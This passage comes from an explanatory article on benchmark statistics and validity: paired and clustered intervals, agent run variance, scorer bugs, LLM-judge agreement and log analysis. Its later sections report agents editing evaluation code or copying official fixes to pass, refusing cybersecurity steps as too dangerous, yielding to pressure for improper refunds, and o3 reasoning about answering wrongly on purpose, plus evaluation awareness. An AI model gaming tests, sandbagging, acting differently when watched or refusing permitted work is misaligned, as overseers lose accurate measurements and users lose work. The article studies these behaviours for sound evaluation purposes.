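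Pooling all the trials gives an interval that is wrong for both purposes. If an evaluator runs 100 items four times each and treats the results as 400 separate questions, the standard error in the example above is 2.3 points. The correct figures for the two purposes are 2.9 and 2.1 points.

The wider interval assumes that benchmark items are drawn at random from a defined population. They rarely are, because people write them or collect whatever is available. The interval accounts for random sampling variation but not for bias in how the items were chosen.

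### Comparing models on the same items

Model B's standard error is 1.9 points. If A and B had answered different items, the error of the gap between them would be

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.79² + 1.88²) = 2.6 points

and the 95% interval would be 3 points plus or minus 5.1. By this calculation, B could well be the better model.

But A and B answered the same 500 items, and hard items tend to be hard for both. Both models solved 370 items and neither solved 85. A alone solved 30, and B alone solved 15. To use this information, Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item. The difference is +1 on 30 items, −1 on 15 and 0 on the other 455. Its average is 0.03, the same 3 points as before, and its variance is

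(30 + 15)/500 − 0.03² = 0.0891

The standard error is √(0.0891/500), or 1.3 points, so the interval shrinks to 3 points plus or minus 2.6 and no longer includes zero. The same result follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' item scores, which here is 0.74:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Pairing requires no data beyond the item-level results. A reader who has only the two averages cannot do it unless the evaluator also publishes the correlation or the paired error. Miller therefore suggests reporting these for each pair of models being compared.

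### Items that come in groups

The paired calculation still assumes 500 independent items. Suppose they are 100 passages with five questions each. If A understands a passage better than B does, A will probably gain on several of the questions about it, so five questions about one passage provide less evidence than five unrelated ones.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With groups of m items, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

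design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of five, if the differences between A and B have a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, about 1.48, and the margin of error increases from 2.6 to 3.9 points.

| Calculation | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | −2.1 to 8.1 points |
| Paired | 0.4 to 5.6 points |
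| Paired, items in groups of five | −0.9 to 6.9 points |

Pairing had made the evidence for A's lead convincing, but the grouped interval is again compatible with no difference. The grouped interval is the right one if the items really come in groups of five.

An evaluator who has the data doesn't need to know ρ in advance. Miller's clustered standard error starts from the ordinary variance and adds, for every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group, the product of their deviations from the average:

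SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is an item's score, or the difference between two models' scores on it. If answers to items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On real data from Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it changed the standard error by only 10%.

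This correction needs a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, where each template generates many variants of a school mathematics problem. The standard deviation of a small model's score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still below 95%.

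Intervals become less reliable when the tasks come from fewer sources. If all 40 tasks in a subset of SWE-bench Verified come from one software repository, an evaluator cannot estimate from the data how much repositories differ, and resampling repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimates ρ beforehand from other results, such as earlier models' public scores, and widens the interval accordingly. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated mathematics sets. Because ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and about 0.04 for the repositories, an evaluator cannot safely reuse a value from a different benchmark.

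### Small benchmarks

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that many current benchmarks are too small for the theorem to apply. Expert-written items are expensive, so new tests often have only tens or hundreds of them, and larger tests often consist of small subtasks.

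The formula √(a(1 − a)/n) fails most visibly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 of 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the true accuracy were certainly 100%. If the model gets 19 right, the 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%. The errors are less visible at moderate accuracies. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed items at random many times and measures the spread of the averages, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

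They recommend two replacements for a single accuracy. The Wilson interval is

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Bayesian alternative treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After c correct answers out of n, the distribution for the accuracy is Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 out of 20, both intervals start at 83.9%, with Wilson's ending at 100% and the Bayesian one at 99.9%, so both include accuracies well below the observed 100%.

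For grouped items and paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues find no comparably simple formula, so they use Bayesian models of the full structure of the data. In their simulations, the clustered standard error was also too small when there was little data. Their tests somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the simulated accuracies are drawn from the same uniform distribution that these methods assume. But when they simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

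Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of items but decline to name an exact threshold, so the two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. For model A's score of 400 out of 500, the standard interval is 76.5% to 83.5% and Wilson's is 76.3% to 83.3%. Since Wilson's method is better, takes one line of code and does no harm on large benchmarks, there seems to be little reason to keep the standard formula for a single accuracy.

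### Modelling the items

Statisticians in other fields often analyse such data with a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version for benchmarks, a model's chance p of getting an item right depends on the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1 for any ability and difficulty. The equation is "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities (the abilities of the models under test) with random ones (the difficulties of items drawn from a larger population).

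Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to plain averages. The intervals were narrower than those from averaging repeated trials, which were narrower than those from the simple formula.

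The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, that trials are independent given ability and difficulty, and that an item is equally hard for all models of the same ability. If a benchmark mixed trivial items with nearly impossible ones, with few in between, the bell curve would fit badly and the narrow intervals could be misleading. Evaluators can relax some of these assumptions by adding terms, and NIST notes that the approach provides some ways to check them. Plain averages need fewer assumptions, so they are a sensible check on the statistical model's results.

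The fitted model also describes the benchmark. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. Despite the similar averages, the models' results on the table problems varied less between trials of the same question, and more between questions, than their results on the logic problems.

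### How much repeated runs can help

The variance formula limits what an evaluator can gain by running the same items again. The most that repetition can divide the variance by is

1 + E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)

For the 100-item example, this ratio is 5.25, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by more than half. The gain can be much smaller on real benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. The median ratio was 1.34, so repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the typical model and at most 23% for the most variable one.

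The ratio was low because, on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues caution that a higher temperature, or a benchmark with more items of middling difficulty, would give a higher ratio. Their pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for these 99, both larger errors than in the earlier example. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard.

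Still, two or three runs are worth having, because an evaluator with one run per item cannot tell the two parts of the variance apart, and so cannot compute the interval for benchmark accuracy. Beyond that, the choice depends on cost. If a new problem costs c_p and one model reply costs c_g, the number of runs that gives the most precision for the money is

√(E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p) × c_p/c_g)

On this benchmark, repeating problems is worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a reply. Problems that experts write and check will usually cost more than that.

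Agents' scores vary more from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. The extremes of ten runs usually lie about three standard deviations apart, so most single runs are closer to the average than these ranges might suggest. Even so, an improvement of 2 or 3 points based on one run of each agent could easily be due to chance.

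An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a small difference between runs can grow. In one case, two runs of the same model at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One run looked in a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

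One of the combinations, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the variance formula, variation between runs accounts for roughly half the variance of a single-run score, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest. Averaging over unlimited runs would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by about 30%, twice as much as for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, but would still leave a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of tasks.

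Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. Suppose the model's chance p of answering correctly on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Var(p) is then 1/12 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6, so the total variance for one trial is 1/4. At temperature zero, every p above one half becomes 1 and every p below it becomes 0. This removes the randomness on each item but raises Var(p) to 1/4, so the total for one trial is unchanged and extra trials can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%.

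In the agent experiments, setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation between runs for any of the six model-scaffold pairs. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate with the other scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### Planning the number of items and trials

An evaluator can use the same quantities before a test to find out whether it is large enough. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To detect a true gap of δ between two models with 80% power, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a paired comparison needs

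n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

items, where V is the variance of the item-by-item difference. With several trials per item, V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B. Here ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' chances of success, and each σ² is one model's E[p(1 − p)].

For models A and B, V was 0.0891. Detecting a true gap of 3 points with 80% power would take about 780 independent items, or about 1,700 if they came in groups of five with ρ = 0.3. With 500 independent items, the chance of detecting a 3-point gap was about 61%, and the smallest gap detectable with 80% power was 3.7 points.

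Because δ is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Under Miller's assumptions about typical items, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Many good benchmarks are smaller, and extra trials can help with those. In his example, going from one trial to ten on a benchmark of 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to under 8.

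Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)² complete runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference in mean score that the comparison should detect.

| True gap | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

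These numbers apply to benchmark accuracy. After 36 runs of each agent, an evaluator could be fairly confident of detecting a 1-point difference between two agents on these 500 tasks. The evaluator would use the formula with n to assess whether that difference would hold on other software repairs.

### Average success and consistency

More runs also show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which an average can't show. Suppose two agents both average 70% on a set of tasks. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of success on every task. After a single run, their results look the same. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a user can find the tasks on which the steady agent fails and route them elsewhere, but can't do that for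 the erratic one.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 70% | 99.8% |
| Success on all five (pass^5) | 70% | 16.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

The last row uses a consistency measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is useful only alongside the average success rate.

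Evaluators have to calculate pass@k and pass^k task by task. If an agent succeeds in c of m trials on a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of m. With 4 successes in 10 trials, pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%, and pass^3 is 4/120, or 3%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

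Applying the simpler formulas to an overall success rate can give badly wrong answers. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with R2E-Gym. If every task had that chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. Its results fall between those of the steady agent and the erratic one. Devstral-2, with the other scaffold, averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

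Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs on each of 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, after removing 24 with errors. They treat consistency as one part of reliability, along with robustness to changed conditions, the ability to predict one's own failures, and safety. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but their overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved only a little. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

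They tested only one scaffold per benchmark, and 26 tasks leave a wide margin of error. With only five runs per task, agents also look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0, but its success rate in five runs can never be exactly 50%, and its measured consistency would average 0.2.

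## Whether the pipeline measures what it claims

The confidence intervals so far do not account for the possibility that the pipeline malfunctions or tests the wrong thing, so a broken scorer would not widen them.

Verification means checking that a pipeline follows its specification. Validity is how well the specified procedure measures the intended construct. Suppose a bank's specification requires the scorer to pass any reply that states the correct fee. If the code rejects "£5.00" because the answer key has "£5", the pipeline fails verification. Now suppose the code works perfectly, but every question comes from the printed price list, while real customers mostly ask about charges they don't understand. The pipeline then passes verification but has poor validity.

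Suppose a model scores 80% on this test and the bank concludes that the model can handle customers' questions about fees. That conclusion depends on four premises.

1. The grading is correct, so the replies that pass are right and the ones that fail are wrong.
2. The items represent the ability that the conclusion is about.
3. The model succeeded by using that ability, and failed for lack of it.
4. The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

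### Correct grading

The simplest test of a scorer is to give it the benchmark's own reference answers, which should score 100%. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with lm-eval and the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set. The reference solutions scored about 70%.

Each reference solution puts its final answer inside a "boxed" typesetting command. The harness stripped the box and passed the answer to Math-Verify, a library that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Without the box, the library could not read some answers, such as the fraction 9/7 in typesetting code, so it returned nothing and the item scored 0. The developers of lm-eval fixed the bug by passing the library the whole solution, which raised the reference score to 100%. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, versions before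 0.4.8, released in August 2025, may have underestimated models on this task. If the scorer rejected 30% of correct answers, a model that got 80% right would have scored 56%. The real loss would depend on how often the model's answers took a form the library could not read.

A scorer that passes everything will pass all the reference answers, so the evaluator also needs to test it on replies that should fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In 38% of its airline tasks, the simulated customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. On these tasks, the scorer passes the agent if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o,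 which passed 35%.

| Control | Expected score | Likely cause of a different score |
|---|---|---|
| Known-good solution | 100% | The scorer rejects right answers, or the environment is broken |
| Agent that does nothing | 0% | Some tasks pass by default |
| Agent that outputs everything it can find | 0% | The scorer looks for the answer and ignores the rest |

The last control also worked on τ-bench. A few tasks count as passed if the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent can pass them by printing the whole database.

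The τ-bench scorer is right to pass agents that leave the database alone when a request is forbidden, but a pass gives little evidence of ability, because an agent that can't read the rules gets the same result. The do-nothing score is best treated as a baseline, like the 25% that a model can get by guessing on four-option questions, and agents that score near it have shown very little ability.

Controls take little effort and catch gross errors, but they miss subtler ones. KernelBench tests whether models can write code for graphics processors. It runs the code on random numbers but always uses the same array shapes and memory layouts, so code that breaks on other shapes can pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs marked correct by 31 percentage points. They also applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had grading flaws, and seven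 had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible requirements.

### Defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated auditing and attempts to exploit its tasks before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the benchmark in *Benchmarks as Software* (ICML 2026), and Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published a longer version in November. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks.

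The audit combined user reports, logs of earlier attempts and reviews by AI agents. One agent collected the evidence on each task, another proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and a third challenged the diagnosis and reran the reference solution. The agents could only propose changes, which human maintainers accepted or rejected.

In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the limits on memory, disk space or time were too tight. (Some tasks had more than one defect.)

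Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the original benchmark and on the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, while the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, where 1 means identical order. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. Agents passed each of them at most 15% of the time before the tests were repaired and more than half the time afterward. In many of the earlier attempts, the agents had probably solved the task but been marked wrong.

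The stable ranking makes sense if a defect costs most agents about the same. An impossible task lowers everyone's score and leaves their order alone. But 0.958 allows more movement than it seems to. Ignoring ties, the Spearman correlation for n agents is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an agent moved. With 19 agents and ρ = 0.958, the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical move was about 1.6 places. Some agents moved three. The correlation is high partly because the 19 agents differ so much in strength that no plausible repair would put the weakest above the strongest.

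A flawed benchmark can therefore show that one agent is much stronger than another, but it is unreliable for ranking agents of similar ability and even less reliable for measuring what an agent can do in absolute terms. If all 28 defective tasks had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 69%, and a reader might have mistaken that ceiling for a limit of the technology. Even the rough ranking is reliable only when defects affect all agents similarly. In Berriche and colleagues' audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, several failures affected only a single model, and the rankings changed far more.

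Repairs can lower scores as well as raise them. Some made the tests stricter, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Maintainers also can't leave this work to AI reviewers. The AI review workflow flagged 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and only 57% of its flags were for such tasks. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because it had helped to choose the repairs. In a separate trial on 34 tasks from another benchmark, people confirmed 12 of its 14 flags but also found defects it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

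### Checking an LLM judge

Evaluators can also start testing an LLM judge with replies known to be good or bad, but a judge's errors tend to be less regular than those caused by a bug. To measure the judge's errors, evaluators have people grade a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts, then compare the two sets of grades.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 152 | 8 | 160 |
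| People fail | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

They agree on 176 replies, or 88%. That sounds good until one notices that a judge that passed every reply would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own pass rate but gave verdicts at random. People passed 80% and the judge 84%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16, or 70.4%. With observed agreement of 0.88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.704)/(1 − 0.704), or about 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that passed everything would get 0.

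Correcting for chance agreement also matters in real data. When Buchanan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini which of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks were defective, the models agreed on 69 (78%), but their kappa was only 0.55.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient, whereas the table shows that this judge passes 40% of the wrong replies and fails only 5% of the right ones. Two judges can also have a high kappa and both be wrong, since they may share a mistake. Comparing the judge with people is better evidence, at least where people can grade reliably. People often disagree on subjective questions, so the evaluator needs several graders to find out how much agreement is possible.

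*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) lists known biases of LLM judges. Some prefer longer replies, and some favour their own output or that of similar models. When a judge picks the better of two replies, the order in which it sees them can affect its choice. An overall kappa can hide such a bias. For example, a judge might be slightly too strict with nine models and much too lenient with the tenth. Before using a judge to compare models, the evaluator should therefore check its errors on each model's replies separately.

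If the judge has a measurable bias, the evaluator can correct the score for it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests prediction-powered inference, which combines many judge verdicts with a few human ones. In its basic form, the estimate is

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge passes 86% of 2,000 further replies. On the 200 labelled replies, people passed 80% and the judge 84%, a difference of −4 points, so the corrected score is 82%. Its variance is approximately

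Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

with N = 2,000 and n = 200, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The 200 human grades alone would have given 2.8 points, so this judge's 2,000 verdicts have added almost nothing. A judge that disagreed with people on only 4 of the 200 replies would have brought the standard error down to about 1.3 points. The method removes the bias of a poor judge but can't make its verdicts informative.

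The formula requires the labelled replies to be a random sample of those the evaluator wants to score. That conflicts with common advice on validating judges. Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately including uncertain cases and rare categories, which is a good way to find a judge's mistakes. An evaluator who uses such a sample in the formula has to weight the replies to undo the selection, or the correction will be biased.

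### Items that represent the ability

Even if every answer is graded correctly, the items may not be a fair sample of what the score is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark developers deal with this problem. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. A team of 29 expert reviewers selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

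About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark measured, but almost half of the concepts they defined were contested, such as harmlessness. In 61% of cases the concept was a composite of several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their items from readily available datasets. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

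These percentages are uncertain. For 46 articles that were reviewed twice, the average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, so reviewers often disagreed about questions such as whether a definition was contested. The review also covers only academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, the share using statistics is so low that only a very large error could mean the practice is common.

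Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations.

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, and control for other skills such as following a format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Report the limitations of any reused dataset.
5. Prepare for models having seen the items before.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
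7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the validity of the benchmark, with reasons for each step from definition to score.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. It is a set of school mathematics problems that its developers described as useful for probing informal reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. The developers gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not count as failures of reasoning, but the calculator isn't part of the benchmark, so other testers may leave it out. Bean and colleagues suggest that the scorer could instead accept an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and compute the result. They judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics and ask for more clarity when people extend its results to logical reasoning.

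Reused items can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model would handle awkward numbers.

#### Testing validity with correlations

Researchers can also study validity using benchmark scores. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. Each should agree less with a benchmark that measures something else, which is called discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test both. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, using the developers' descriptions where necessary, and compared the rankings.

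Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly with each other. By contrast, capability benchmarks labelled "reasoning" often correlated as strongly with those labelled "knowledge" or some other ability as with each other. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

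The evidence on capability benchmarks is weaker than it might appear, because larger and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so benchmarks of quite different abilities could rank them alike. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed are strongly correlated among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age, but a vocabulary test doesn't measure running. Weak correlations between safety benchmarks don't necessarily indicate a flaw either. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, two benchmarks may define a broad term such as bias differently, and both definitions may be reasonable. The BBQ result is harder to explain this way, because a score that correlates more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias is at least not good evidence about bias. Such correlations are probably most useful for identifying benchmarks whose items someone should read.

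### Success through the intended ability

A model can give the right answer to a representative item for the wrong reason. It may have seen the item before (discussed in the next section), or it may find a shortcut during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects documented cases of such shortcuts. Agents asked to fix a bug have found the official fix in the project's version history, and others have edited the evaluation code to report success.

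Failures can also mislead. An agent may lack a tool it needs or refuse a task it could have done. In each case, the score looks the same as it would for a genuine success or failure, so the evaluator has to read the logs.

The guide by Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several other organisations describes a procedure for analysing logs. The evaluator defines the purpose of the analysis, organises the logs, reads some of them, and turns the general question into specific signals. The evaluator then builds a scanner (a program or language model that looks for those signals), validates it, and uses the results.

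Large evaluations produce too many logs for anyone to read them all. The guide suggests reading those of successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may be shortcuts, and of runs that hit a limit or a tool error. Agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones are also worth checking.

The guide's main example is Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. An agent had done unexpectedly badly, and the logs showed that it sometimes stopped halfway or declined to go on because a step was "too dangerous". Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because their wording varied, so the researchers had a language model sort the logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The model's choices matched the hand labels on 99% of 400 examples. One researcher did the labelling, so this figure doesn't show whether other people would choose the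 same labels. But it was enough to establish that some of the low scores reflected unwillingness rather than inability, an important difference in a test of dangerous capabilities.

#### What the logs showed on τ-bench

Kirgis and colleagues checked the airline tasks of τ-bench using logs of runs from 13 models. They looked first for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. LLM judges then read the logs and assessed whether each result should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

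Without the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 (success on all five tries) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, or from 10.4 of 50 tasks to 10.0 of 25. The agents had consistently solved almost none of the flawed tasks, so removing them halved the number of tasks but barely changed the number solved on all five tries.

The doubling is real, but the corrected score may be too high. A search that starts from tasks agents fail is good at finding errors that lower scores but tends to miss errors that raise them. Zhu and colleagues found score-raising errors in the same benchmark using an agent that does nothing, and some of the tasks it passes are probably still among the remaining 25. An unbiased score requires examining successes as carefully as failures.

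#### Objections to reading logs

One of three objections Kirgis and colleagues discuss is that developers should just build better benchmarks, with no shortcuts to find. They reply that no designer can foresee everything a capable agent will try. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which was thoroughly reviewed before release, supports this reply.

The argument that results are what count, and that finding a shortcut shows a kind of skill, has some merit. If the shortcut would also exist on the job and the employer wouldn't mind, there is no reason to disallow it. But a copy of the official fix exists only because someone has already fixed the bug, so an agent that relies on it will fail on a new bug.

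The last objection is that scanning logs with language models brings back all the problems of LLM judges. It does, so scanners need the same validation against human labels. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. This seems right for obvious signs, such as a deleted test, but there is less evidence that scanners can detect subtle ones, such as signs of an agent's intentions.

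### Conditions that resemble use

A model's ability can differ from its performance on the job, and time limits are a simple example. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, a scaffold built for the benchmark. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared, so Codex had mainly made the model faster. The original gap therefore matters to someone who needs an answer within minutes, but much less to someone who leaves the agent to work overnight.

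Users can also behave differently from the people or programs in the test. On 13 of the sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules, and Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 13 tasks. Real customers would soon learn to push, so an airline choosing by score would have missed the main difference between the two agents.

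A benchmark's requirements can also differ from those in practice, since passing tests is only part of what a maintainer wants from new code. Kirgis and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark, in which maintainers would have declined to merge half of the solutions that passed the tests.

#### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This difference between test and use is especially hard to remove, and the cues can be small. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, where researchers discovered only later that error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it.

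A model's awareness of being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour. The model might be more careful, which would make it look safer than it is, or it might hide an ability. Kirgis and colleagues quote a log in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly on purpose.

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it doesn't, and that it recognises 70% of the items in a safety benchmark. Its measured refusal rate is

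0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% = 92.6%

while in ordinary use, if it always takes requests as real, the rate is 80%. More items or more trials would only make the 92.6% more precise.

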